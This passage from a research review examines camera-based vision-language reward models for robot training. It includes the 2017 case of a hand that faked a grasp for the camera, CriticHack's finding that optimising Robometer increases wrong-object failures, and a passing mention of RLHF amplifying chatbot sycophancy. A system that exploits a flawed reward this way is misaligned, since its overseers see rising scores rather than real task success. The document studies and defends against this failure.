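If the left-hand side is not zero, the two patches cannot show the same point in space. The coordinates let the network learn which parts of the two pictures could belong together, but they do not provide the distance to anything in them.

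The paper's ablations, which remove parts of the system to see what each one adds, suggest that the geometry contributes least to the gain with two cameras. The next table shows the error on picking up a cube for test cameras at the farthest angles.

| Version | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Average of two single-camera predictions | 0.1014 |
| Joint input, ordinary attention, no geometry, 12,000 training steps | 0.0494 |
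| Joint input, new attention, no geometry, 24,000 steps | 0.0371 |
| Joint input, new attention, geometry, 24,000 steps | 0.0335 |

The first change, training a model on both videos as one sequence, gives about three quarters of the total reduction in error. The next change combines a different attention rule with a longer training run, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed. Adding the geometry reduces the remaining error by about 10%. Geometry helps more with a single camera, where it cut the error on this task by 14% to 27%.

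The details of the attention rule also affect the error. On stacking, the joint model without geometry had an error of 0.0610 at the farthest angles, and a version with geometry and longer training had 0.0516. When Tu and colleagues let simultaneous frames attend to each other and changed where the program reads the final answer, the error rose to 0.0785. It fell to 0.0451 only when they also stopped frames from attending to their own summaries.

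These results come from one training run per version. The second camera was always the same one, which makes the test easier than using two unfamiliar cameras. The gain was smaller on a real robot arm with a fixed camera and a wrist camera, where the mean error over three tasks with cups was 0.103 with averaging and 0.081 with joint processing. The labels for those tasks were based on the assumption that progress rises steadily with time. The demonstrations included no natural failures, although Tu and colleagues also tested reversed, frozen and partly rewound copies of the videos.

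A joint model also can't reuse one stored average embedding per configuration. It has to process the views again for each new instruction, which would take a lot of computation in a search as large as the one in the humanoid study.

### Mistakes in full view

Some failures are visible to the camera and still receive high scores. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, describes a video in which a robot must lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without touching a bowl. The lid hits the bowl, but all three reward models tested still gave high scores, apparently because the hands reached the lid, the lid rose and it approached the table. In another video, a robot pours nuts from a cup towards a plate and spills some outside it, while the scores from two of the models keep rising.

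To measure how common this is, Tian and colleagues used RoboArena, a collection of real robot trials that people had rated from 0 to 100. They took pairs of attempts at the same task and checked whether each reward model gave a higher score to the attempt the human evaluator had rated higher. For picking up and placing objects, the models' rankings matched the human rankings 72% to 77% of the time. For tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard, they matched 52% to 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

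Tian and colleagues blame the training data, which contains few real failures. They support this with an experiment on GVL, which asks a general vision-language model, here GPT-5, to estimate progress. Describing typical failures in words hardly helped, but adding pictures of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. On the hardest tasks, accuracy improved by about 10% when the examples also included a score for each moment of the failed attempt. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gain on new tasks could be smaller.

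One objection is that the reward models lack evidence, since video doesn't record force, touch or sound. Tian and colleagues reply that people can judge these attempts accurately without such signals. This shows that missing sensors don't explain all of the models' mistakes, but it is weaker evidence that the camera views showed enough to judge each attempt. The people who ran the trials may have seen things the cameras did not, and the study doesn't label whether each view was sufficient.

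RRM-Bench-1K has such labels, and its results support the view that misjudged evidence is a large part of the problem. The benchmark contains 704 declines in progress that followed a dropped object or a failed release, and 54 that followed a placement in the wrong location. The general models detected the dropped objects much more often than their overall rate of predicting declines would explain, but they detected wrong placements at little or no more than that rate. Some specialised models detected more of the wrong placements, but none detected more than half. A dropped object is an obvious setback, whereas a product in the wrong basket looks like success unless one checks the instruction. A second camera would show the same wrong basket, so this error is likely to be shared across views.

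The models differ a lot in how highly they score such attempts. Of 34 failed attempts that involved a motion without its intended effect or a violated instruction, Robometer gave 9% a final score as high as the median for successful attempts at the same task. VLAC-8B, another specialised model, gave 72% a score that high.

### From recordings to optimisation

A scorer that does well on recordings is useful for choosing among them. Liang, Lin and colleagues ranked attempts by their final scores and kept the top tenth. Every attempt kept using Robometer was a complete success, as were 93% of those kept using RoboReward, compared with 47% of a random selection. RoboReward did this well despite its poor results on moment-to-moment changes, so the right test depends on how people will use the scores.

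Some evidence also suggests that accuracy on recordings predicts what happens in training. For the correlation reported earlier, Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on recordings that the reward models had not been trained on. But the experiment covered only three simulated tasks, and the robot's policy had already learned from successful demonstrations. The policy probably spent most of its time on behaviour similar to that in the recordings, so the result may not hold for a policy that moves further from them.

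The policies recorded in RRM-Bench-1K were all attempting the task, and none of the evaluators tested had shaped the robots' behaviour. If a certain way of holding an object makes Robometer overestimate progress, the recordings will include it only by accident, whereas training a policy on Robometer's scores would reward it. Similarly, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* that once camera shifts, lighting or backgrounds influence the reward, training can reinforce behaviour unrelated to the task.

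Voigt and colleagues saw a small version of this gap with CLIP. On a fixed set of real photographs, their ordinary fine-tuned model was slightly better at recognising viewpoints than the one trained with random and easily confused views. When a program searched for the best camera position around a 3D object, the ordinary model did worse, because its scores were unpredictable far from the six standard angles. When they scored all the camera positions around a car with the original CLIP, the five best matches for "a picture of a car from the front" included views that made no sense as an answer and that people would be unlikely to put in a test set.

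## Training robots on image-text rewards from one camera or several

Once a policy trains on a visual score, its actions decide what the camera sees, so it can learn to produce misleading views. A simulated robot hand did this in 2017, when the judges were still people. In the same year, Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, described the training method. A person watches two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. The program fits a reward model to these choices, assuming that the person prefers clip 1 with probability

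$$P(1 \succ 2)=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

where R₁ and R₂ are the model's total rewards for the two clips. The policy trains on the reward model while people keep comparing new clips.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a policy that was supposed to grasp an object with a robot hand but instead held the hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case and adds that the human raters had only one perspective.

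Collecting new comparisons during training can correct some of a reward model's errors. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. But new comparisons could not have corrected the hand's behaviour, because every new clip came from the same camera and misled the raters in the same way.

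The researchers addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for the raters to judge how far away things were. A depth cue can therefore sometimes supply the missing evidence without a second camera. OpenAI gives no success rates, so it isn't clear how often the trick occurred or how well the lines worked on other objects.

### CLIP as the judge, with one camera

Rocamonde and colleagues replaced the human judges with CLIP and trained a simulated humanoid on the image-text score from one camera. The simulator's standard camera moves with the figure, which can make some poses impossible to judge. They fixed the camera in place, angled slightly down at the figure, and gave the figure and background more realistic colours. For the kneeling task, they tested these changes in turn:

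| Camera | Textures | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 36% |
| Original | More realistic | 91% |
| Fixed, angled down | More realistic | 100% |

The new textures matter more here, but once they had raised success to 91%, the camera could add at most nine points. No run combined the new camera with the old textures, and kneeling is only one task, so the table is weak evidence of how much camera placement matters elsewhere.

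Rocamonde and colleagues trained a policy four times for each task and kept the version with the highest CLIP reward. One of them watched 100 episodes and counted an episode as a success if the figure held the pose for at least half of it. Kneeling in the air did not count. This is a reasonable check for over-optimisation, because choosing the version with the highest reward should favour any that had learned to exploit CLIP's errors. Five of the eight tasks still reached 100%, including the lotus position and the splits. "Hands on hips" reached 64%, and "arms crossed" and "standing on one leg" failed completely.

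A single rater who is also an author may be biased, as the paper acknowledges. A rater who watches from the reward camera can also catch errors in how the scorer judged the visible evidence, but will miss whatever that camera doesn't show.

With the largest CLIP model as the scorer, the humanoid learned to kneel in 100% of episodes, but with three smaller ones it never did. On images that a person had labelled as kneeling or not kneeling, the scores matched the labels slightly better with each increase in model size, so this gradual improvement could not have been used to predict the jump from 0% to 100%.

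### Four cameras, one at a time

A still image can't show movement, so if the reward measures how well an image matches "a humanoid robot running", a policy can earn a high reward by holding the pose that looks most like running. *MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores videos of the robot filmed from the front, the back and both sides.

Only one camera films at a time. The program renders one episode in nine, from one of the four directions, and ViCLIP, a CLIP-type model for video, scores segments of 64 frames against the text. The scores depend on the camera as well as the behaviour, since front views often score higher. MVR therefore doesn't use them directly as rewards. It trains a small network f to rate the relevance of each physical state, such as a set of joint angles, so that for any two filmed sequences

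$$\sigma\big(\bar f(\mathbf{s})-\bar f(\mathbf{s}')\big)\approx\sigma\big(\psi(\mathbf{o})-\psi(\mathbf{o}')\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here ψ(o) is the video-text score of video o, and f̄(s) is the average relevance of the states s that the video shows. This is the 2017 comparison rule with a video model in place of the human rater.

The network receives no information about which camera recorded a video, so if similar movements appear from all four sides, a high score from the front and a low one from the back should pull the relevance towards a value in between. Another training term makes the network represent two sequences as similar when ViCLIP embeds their videos close together.

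The policy then trains on

$$r(s)=r_{\text{task}}(s)+w\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\log\sigma\big(f(s)-f(s')\big)\big]$$

where the states s′ come from the ten best-scoring sequences so far. The first term is the simulator's own reward, for example for running at the right speed. The weight w is 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5, whichever works best for the task.

In Luo and colleagues' formula, the visual term doesn't quite vanish once the robot's behaviour matches the best sequences, although they write that it does. When f(s) equals f(s′), the term is −log 2, or about −0.69, and a higher relevance would still increase the reward. In a test on sitting down, the size of the term late in successful episodes fell to about 23% of its value early in training, so the incentive to raise the visual score weakens but doesn't disappear.

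They tested MVR on nine simulated humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench and measured success by the simulator's total reward per episode, which can reach 1,000. MVR had the highest average on five of the nine. On the running task it scored 749, compared with 648 for the same learning algorithm without visual rewards and 15 for a version of Rocamonde and colleagues' method that combined single-image CLIP scores with the task reward. A score of 15 is what one would expect if the robot froze in a running pose. But MVR also differs from that method in using video and a different reward formula, so the cameras may not explain the whole gap.

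A better test of the cameras is to run MVR with each of them alone:

| Task | 0° only | 90° only | 180° only | 270° only | All four in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 914 | 929 | 912 | 931 | 919 |
| Run | 611 | 651 | 875 | 568 | 749 |
| Walk on slopes | 560 | 639 | 647 | 658 | 735 |
| Sit on a movable chair | 528 | 659 | 452 | 724 | 757 |

Luo and colleagues report that using four views instead of one raised results on the last three tasks by 98, 96 and 98 points. Those figures match a comparison with the 90° camera. Compared with the best single camera for each task, four views did 126 points worse on the first of the three and 77 and 33 points better on the other two. Each result averages only three training runs, and the standard deviations for the two gains range from 109 to 206, so both gains could be due to chance.

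Someone setting up a new task won't know in advance which camera is best. Using all four gains 73 points over the average single camera on running, 109 on slopes and 166 on sitting. Several cameras therefore seem most useful as protection against choosing a bad one. The sitting results also fit the blue-box problem. The two side cameras did better than the front and back ones, and Luo and colleagues think this is because the distance between robot and chair is easier to see from the side.

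All these runs included the simulator's task reward. When the policy trained on the visual term alone, its result stayed below 10 on all four tasks, even though ViCLIP's raw scores had a correlation of 0.91 with success across 100 attempts at sitting. It is unclear from these results whether the policy had found movements that fool the scorer or had failed to learn anything. It is also unclear whether several cameras would make a visual reward safe to optimise on its own.

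The simulator's hand-written reward is also a proxy. On the sitting task, it is high when the robot is close to the chair, even if the robot is sitting on a chair leg or on the very edge. MVR's visual term is low for those poses, so here the learned score corrects an error in the hand-written one.

Luo and colleagues filmed every rendered episode from all four sides and gave ViCLIP the four videos joined together, but the results fell by between 39 points (standing) and 246 points (sitting). Joint processing did help on fixed recordings, where Tu and colleagues used it to cut errors by 41% to 69% compared with averaging. However, they had fine-tuned their model on paired videos, while Luo and colleagues used ViCLIP unchanged.

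Adding a camera on the robot's wrist had mixed effects across ten tabletop tasks. Success rose from 60% to 80% for pushing an object past a wall and for unplugging a peg, but fell from 50% to 20% for pushing a block backwards. Average success barely changed, from 54% to 51%. Each task had five training runs, so the differences on individual tasks are uncertain.

### Six cameras averaged at every step

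Ateş, Kahraman and Topal (2026), in *RMTL*, train a simulated arm to pick up a red cube. At every step, six fixed cameras render the scene and a CLIP-type model scores each image. The plain average of the six scores is the reward for PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

Scores from different cameras can differ at the same instant because each camera shows different evidence. The gripper may hide the cube from one of them. A close-up doesn't show where the whole arm is, while a wide view shows too little detail to judge whether the fingers touch the cube. With a single camera, the reward can drop just because the arm has moved into the line of sight. When the reward is the average of six cameras' scores, a drop of 0.3 in one score lowers it by only 0.05. Averaging limits false gains in the same way, so a gripper that seems to hold the cube from only one angle raises the reward by a sixth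 as much as it would with that camera alone.

Each camera's score also uses a neutral sentence, "a robot gripper and a red cube on a table", an idea taken from Rocamonde and colleagues. If x_v is the embedding of camera v's image, e that of the target sentence and b that of the neutral one, then

$$r_v=1-\tfrac12\big\|P\,(x_v-e)\big\|^2,\qquad P=\alpha\,\frac{dd^{\top}}{\|d\|^2}+(1-\alpha)I,\qquad d=e-b$$

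With α = 0.9, a difference along the line from the neutral sentence to the target counts 100 times as much as an equally large difference at right angles to it, so the score mostly reflects progress on the task rather than the rest of the picture. Because the distance is squared, the average reward is slightly lower when the position along that line varies between cameras than when every camera gives the same mean position. The reward therefore mildly favours arrangements that look right from every camera.

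Ateş and colleagues plot the six cameras' average score alongside one camera's score for two episodes, and the average is smoother in both. This is weak evidence, and a smooth reward can still be wrong if all six cameras share an error. But the cameras are at different heights, which makes a shared error like the horizon error less likely.

The trained arm picked up the cube in about 98% of 1,000 test episodes. The simulator counted a pickup when, for two steps in a row, the gripper was within 2.5 cm of the cube and the cube was at least 2 cm above the table. This check doesn't use the image-text score, but the policy also received a bonus of 1 for passing it during training. Because there was only one cube to pick up, the task can't reveal the wrong-object failures that *CriticHack* (2026) reports.

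The cameras' contribution to the 98% is unknown because the full method also uses three target sentences, one each for approaching, pinching and lifting the cube. With a single sentence, training failed whether it used six cameras or one. Ateş and colleagues don't report a run with three sentences and one camera, which would isolate the effect of the extra views.

The choice of sentence may also prevent the trick from 2017. During the first stage of training, a rule picks the sentence based on the true distance between gripper and cube, and it uses the sentences about pinching and lifting only when that distance is within 15 cm. A gripper close to the camera but far from the cube would therefore get no reward for appearing to pinch it. In the final version, a small network picks the sentence, but it is first trained to imitate the rule and still picks the same sentence 73% of the time.

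### Changing only the number of cameras

An older experiment, *PixL2R* (2020), comes closest to isolating the effect of the number of views. Goyal, Niekum and Mooney trained their own scorer on videos of a simulated robot arm and human-written descriptions. A separate image network processes each camera's frames, and the program combines the networks' outputs before comparing the video with the text, rather than averaging a separate score for each view.

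Goyal and colleagues added the score φ to the simulator's reward as a bonus for improvement:

$$F_t=\gamma\,\phi(s_t)-\phi(s_{t-1})$$

Here s_t is everything the robot has done up to step t, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to γᵀφ(s_T) − φ(s₀), because the intermediate terms cancel. A policy that briefly earns an undeserved high score gets a bonus and then loses it when the score falls. In theory, a bonus of this form doesn't change which policy is best, only how quickly the robot finds it.

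The next table shows how often the robot completed its task during 500,000 training steps, according to the simulator. The figures are averages over 16 scenarios.

| Reward | Mean successful episodes |
|---|---|
| Simulator's reward only | 79.4 |
| With a score from one camera | 100.4 |
| With a score from three cameras | 126.9 |

The one-camera scorer used whichever of the three views did best on validation data, so a poor choice of camera is unlikely to explain its lower result. The improvement over the simulator's reward alone was statistically significant with three cameras (p = 0.034) but not with one (p = 0.38), though neither test compares three cameras directly with one. Some of the gap may also be noise, since a version that ignored word order reached 138.3, even though ignoring word order should hardly help.

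The experiment is also a weak test of over-optimisation, because it measures how fast the robot learns and uses a bonus designed to leave the best policy unchanged. None of these studies trains policies on a visual score alone, changes only the number of cameras, and checks success with a measure not used in training.

### What extra cameras cost

The amount of computation depends mainly on how often the program scores an image. Rocamonde and colleagues trained a humanoid for 10 million steps in each run, with one CLIP score per step, and spread the rendering and scoring over four graphics processors. Six cameras would raise the number of images from 10 million to 60 million. The arm that learned from six cameras needed about 600,000 steps in its first stage alone, or 3.6 million images.

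MVR avoids most of this computation. It films one episode in nine, each from a single camera, which produces about 1.1 million frames in a run of 10 million steps. A humanoid run takes about four hours on a single graphics card. The small network then computes the reward from the robot's physical state, without rendering anything. More camera positions require no extra computation, but each position then films fewer episodes. Filming from all four sides at once quadrupled the computation for rendering and scoring and gave worse results.

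On a real robot, somebody has to mount each camera and keep its view clear. The usual arrangement in *UniviewVLA* (2026), a study of robot policies that work from several images, is one camera facing the workspace and one on the wrist. The reward model can use different cameras from the policy. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot arm learns one task through a camera on its gripper, while the reward model always uses an outside view because the result is easier to judge from there. Cameras used only for the reward can be removed after training.

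Software can also generate the missing views. In *UniviewVLA*, a third physical camera raised the policy's average success on a set of simulated tasks from 93.0% to 95.2%, and views generated from the two existing cameras raised it to 95.8%. The generated views helped the policy choose its actions but were not used to reward it. Basing a reward on them would be riskier, because if neither real camera can see whether the fingers are touching the cube, the generated view is only a guess, and a policy could learn to act in ways that make the guess wrong.

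## Policy training checked against what the robot physically did

A simulator records exactly how far every drawer and cube has moved, so researchers can train a robot on a visual score and check the result against that record instead of against another scorer. *CriticHack* does this for two tasks and repeats one of them on a physical robot. Its main finding is that training on a learned reward can make a robot succeed more often and also act on the wrong object more often.

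In the drawer task, the robot must open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer is already partly open. If the robot pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further and doesn't complete the task, the episode counts as a wrong-object failure. In the stacking task, the robot must put a bright red cube on a wooden block. A second cube, the decoy, is either blue or almost the same red. Stacking the decoy instead counts as a wrong-object failure.

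A diffusion policy controls the robot by turning random noise into a short sequence of movements in several steps. The researchers first trained the policy on demonstrations, then fine-tuned it with PPO for 5,040 episodes per run. The reward model received eight frames of each episode from one camera, separate from the two that the policy uses. In most runs, the reward was Robometer's estimated probability of success at the last frame. In others, it was the grade from RoboReward-8B, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Control runs used the same starting policy and training method, but the reward was how far the middle drawer was actually open, taken from the simulator.

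### Success and wrong-object failures rise together

Before fine-tuning, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test episodes and had a wrong-object failure in 14.1%. The table shows the average changes after training, in percentage points.

| Reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
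| True drawer opening | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in the five Robometer runs and changed by −0.4 to +4.1 points in the five control runs. The ranges don't overlap, so a permutation test gives p = 0.008, the lowest possible value with five runs per group. Three further runs with each reward showed the same pattern. Across all eight runs per reward, Robometer produced 8.3 points more wrong-object failures than the control, with a 95% interval of 5.0 to 11.6.

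Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues published a recipe for training a real robot with Robometer. The reward subtracts a penalty for every step and adds the progress estimate, and the episode ends when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In drawer episodes from a more restricted policy, the estimate passed this threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures and 73% of successes. It also passed the threshold earlier in wrong-object failures, at step 236 of 300 on average compared with step 295 for successes, which reduces the total step penalty.

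Robometer had seemed to avoid this kind of mistake when Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained a robot to move a bowl from a dish rack to a table. It produced no false positives, while RoboReward gave full marks to 45 failed episodes, often because the robot had handled another object. Robometer's training on videos of the wrong task may have helped, but tasks drawn from a large collection probably differ in much more than the object, unlike two drawers in one cabinet, which look alike and open the same way. *CriticHack* recommends training reward models on examples in which a robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

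The researchers also trained from a second starting policy, which had already learned from both reward models. Training with Robometer again raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8 points. They compared the same test episodes before and after training, across five runs. Of the episodes that had first failed in some other way, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes turned into wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures turned into successes. So the robot had learned to open drawers more often, including the wrong one, rather than opening the wrong drawer in episodes where it used to succeed.

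### The same policies on a physical robot

The researchers then ran the policies, without further training, on a Franka Research 3 arm in front of a full-size copy of the simulated cabinet, with 120 trials per condition. The starting policy had wrong-object failures in 8.3% of trials, compared with 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after control training. The 14.2-point difference between the two rewards has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points. Each of the three Robometer runs had 9 to 11 wrong-object failures in 40 trials, and each control run had 3 to 5.

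Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the control reward. The interval for the Robometer gain, −2.5 to +15.9 points, includes zero, so the physical trials give better evidence for the rise in wrong-object failures than for the rise in success.

### Why both usual checks passed

Someone deciding whether to trust a reward model would usually check that it separates successes from failures and that success rises during training. Robometer passed both checks. The first check often uses AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with 0.5 meaning chance. On the starting policy's episodes, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 for successes against all failures but only 0.539 against wrong-object failures.

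The overall figure is a weighted average. If w is the share of failures that involve the wrong object, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{all}}=w\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong object}}+(1-w)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{other}}$$

The starting policy had 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, so the wrong-object share of failures, w, is 0.17. Most of the other failures made little progress and were easy to recognise, and Robometer separated the 352 from successes with an AUROC of 0.914. Even if it had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

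To find out whether Robometer's score depends on which drawer the instruction names, the researchers changed the instruction and scored the same recordings again:

| Instruction | Robot opened the middle drawer | Robot opened the upper drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| "open the middle drawer" | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| "open the top drawer" | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| "pick up the cup" | 0.012 | 0.017 |

Both scores fall almost to zero when the instruction is for a cup, so they do depend on the instruction. But when the instruction is to open the top drawer, episodes in which the robot opened the middle one still score higher, and by a wider margin than before. RoboReward-8B also grades the wrong-drawer episodes higher, at 4.91 on average against 4.83. Subtracting the score for the other drawer's instruction doesn't help, because the difference ranks most wrong-object failures above successes.

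### Which outcomes training makes more common

The second check passed because training on Robometer really did improve success. To explain why it raised wrong-object failures as well, the researchers treat training as a search for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here r(τ) is the score of an episode τ, π₀ is the starting policy, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. Now define a new policy by reweighting the starting policy's episodes:

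$$\pi_\beta(\tau)=\frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

Solving this for r(τ) and substituting it into the objective gives

$$\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$$

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π_β. The best policy is therefore the starting policy with each episode's probability multiplied by an exponential function of its score, which is why it is called an exponential tilt. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows the same equivalence for language models.

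Adding up the episodes in an outcome class c, such as success, gives its new share:

$$p_\beta(c)=p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}\mid c]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}]}$$

When optimisation is weak, β is large and e^{r/β} is close to 1 + r/β. If μ_c is the starting mean score of the class and μ that of all episodes, then

$$p_\beta(c)\approx p_0(c)\left(1+\frac{\mu_c-\mu}{\beta}\right)$$

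An outcome therefore becomes more common if its mean score is above the average of the episodes it competes with. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same condition for chatbots that agree with users' false beliefs.

On the drawer task, the mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all episodes. Successes are 0.32 above the average and wrong-object failures are 0.29 above it, so both should become more common. Multiplying these gaps by the starting shares gives 0.172 × 0.32 = 0.055 for successes and 0.141 × 0.29 = 0.041 for wrong-object failures. The rule predicts about three extra wrong-object failures for every four extra successes.

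The full formula gives the same ratio. With β set so that the average score rises as much as it did in training, it predicts 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures. Over eight runs, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The prediction for wrong-object failures is too low, possibly because fine-tuning can create new behaviours, while reweighting can only change how often existing ones occur.

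### Predictions made before training

The researchers applied the rule to these drawer runs only after training, so their stacking experiments are a better test. In the stacking experiments, the starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position. When the researchers swapped the cubes, the policy largely switched which one it stacked. A wrong stack therefore replaces a correct one, and the scores to compare are those of these two outcomes.

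Robometer scored stacks higher when they used the cube from the second of the two positions, whichever cube was there. The researchers made a prediction for each of three placements, then trained three policies in each.

| Placement | Mean score, wrong stacks | Mean score, correct stacks | Wrong stacks before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy second | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% → 69% |
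| Near-red decoy first, target second | 0.52 | 0.73 | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, near-red or blue decoy second | 0.45 | 0.67 | 18% → 0% |

They correctly predicted an increase in the first placement only. Training on the true outcome eliminated wrong stacks there, so the placement alone did not cause the increase. In the other two placements, Robometer training raised success to 88% and 84%.

The third result is the least obvious, because half of its episodes use the same placement as the first result. But the policy chooses one position for both decoys, and stacks of the blue decoy score only 0.17. Including them makes the policy favour the first position, and near-red wrong stacks disappear too.

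The rule's prediction depends on which scores are compared. In the second and third placements, wrong stacks scored well above the average of all episodes (0.34 and 0.30). The comparison used for the drawers would therefore have predicted more wrong stacks, but training removed them. The researchers knew which comparison to make because they had seen how the policy responded to swapped cubes. On an unfamiliar task, choosing the comparison could be the hardest part of applying the rule.

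### When success itself falls

Stronger optimisation can eventually reduce success. At any strength, the share of a class changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\log p_\beta(c)}{d(1/\beta)}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r\mid c]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r]$$

The success rate therefore starts to fall once the new policy's average score exceeds the average score of its successes. A simplified example uses the drawer task's starting shares and means. Suppose every success scores 0.64, half of the wrong-object failures score 0.30 and the other half 0.92 (a mean of 0.61), and all remaining failures score 0.18.

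| Strength of optimisation (1/β) | Success | Wrong-object failures | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 1 | 23% | 19% | 58% |
| 5 | 32% | 55% | 13% |
| 10 | 13% | 87% | under 1% |

At first, both outcomes replace low-scoring failures. Once few of those are left, the highest-scoring wrong-object failures also replace successes.

The researchers observed this second regime with a simpler policy. They froze the diffusion policy and trained only a selector, which picks one of 24 fixed noise sequences for the diffusion policy to start from. In two drawer runs with GRPO, a relative of PPO, Robometer's mean score rose from 0.30 to 0.79 and from 0.36 to 0.78. Successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53. Selectors trained on the true outcome reached 54 and 58 successes with the same 24 sequences,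 so the policy could have done much better.

A similar decline occurred with LIV, a CLIP-type scorer. In four stacking runs with a blue decoy, training raised the image-text score by only 0.007 to 0.009, while successes fell from 15–24 to 2–6 out of 64 and wrong stacks rose from 15–21 to 36–53. Policies trained on the true outcome succeeded 51 to 63 times but had a lower LIV score than the starting policy. This is direct evidence that a policy can raise an image-text score while its physical performance gets much worse. However, the same four runs showed no clear rise in wrong stacks with the near-red decoy, and six drawer runs with LIV showed no clear rise in wrong-object failures.

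Across 26 settings with these selectors, the predicted and measured changes had a rank correlation of 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success. The researchers set the strength of the tilt from the score gain they measured after training, so the predictions were only partly forecasts.

### A check before optimisation

To check a proposed reward against this rule, one can record episodes from the starting policy, label their outcomes, score them with the reward, and compare the mean score of wrong-object failures with that of the episodes they compete with. The researchers used 120 to 512 episodes for this check, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Without a simulator, a person can label the videos. In the physical robot's starting trials, wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all trials, so the check would have given reason to avoid Robometer there too.

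The check gave the right answer in all nine studies that fine-tuned the full policy, and in seven of them the researchers made the prediction before training. This is encouraging, but the nine studies used only two tasks and three starting policies between them, so the results are not independent. The check also needs examples of the failure. If the starting policy never opens the wrong drawer, there is no mean score for that behaviour to compare, and the policy might still learn it later in training.

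Training more gently does not solve the problem when the check gives a warning. From the second starting policy, wrong-object failures were already higher after 10 of the 40 training iterations and kept rising at each later measurement. A classifier trained on 384 episodes with simulator labels worked better as a reward, raising success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying its output by Robometer's score gave almost the same result, so Robometer added nothing measurable. But such a classifier needs new labels for each task, which a general reward model is meant to avoid.

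### Putting the other objects back

The researchers also found a repair that needs no outcome labels. After an episode ends, the program restores the simulator to each of the eight moments that Robometer will score. It moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its original position, but leaves the robot and the named object in place. It then re-renders the pictures and gives them to the same Robometer model. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new pictures show that drawer where it started, so the robot gets no credit for moving it.

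On the drawer task, the re-rendered reward reduced the mean score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27. Successes still averaged 0.61. The check therefore predicted no increase in wrong-object failures, and three training runs were consistent with that prediction. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as when the reward was the true drawer opening. In the stacking placement where Robometer had raised wrong stacks to 69%, the re-rendered reward eliminated them and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, the drawer policies trained with the re-rendered reward succeeded in 18.3% of trials and had wrong-object failures in 10.8%.

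Rendering the scene a second time without moving anything back did not help. Three such stacking runs ended with 47 to 91 wrong stacks out of 128, so the benefit comes from resetting the objects. Withholding the reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm did not work either. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successful drawer episodes, the robot had also moved another drawer more than 1 mm. Training with this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

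### Would another camera have helped?

Re-rendering and adding a camera both change the scorer's input, but they address different errors. A second camera can supply missing evidence, such as the depth or hidden contact in the stacking scenes that Tu and colleagues studied. Re-rendering removes visible evidence that wrongly raises the score. It would not fix the error with the humanoid's blue box, because the instruction names the box, so the program would leave it out of reach.

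In the drawer task, another camera view would show the same open drawer but wouldn't clarify which drawer the instruction meant. Robometer scores the middle drawer higher even when the instruction specifies the top one, so averaging its scores over several cameras would probably preserve the error. Liang, Lin and colleagues also treat the two problems separately in their tests of robot recordings. Their videos of wrong objects, wrong destinations and broken ordering rules were the hardest group in which to judge moment-to-moment progress, and most evaluators scored lower on them than a rule that always predicts progress.

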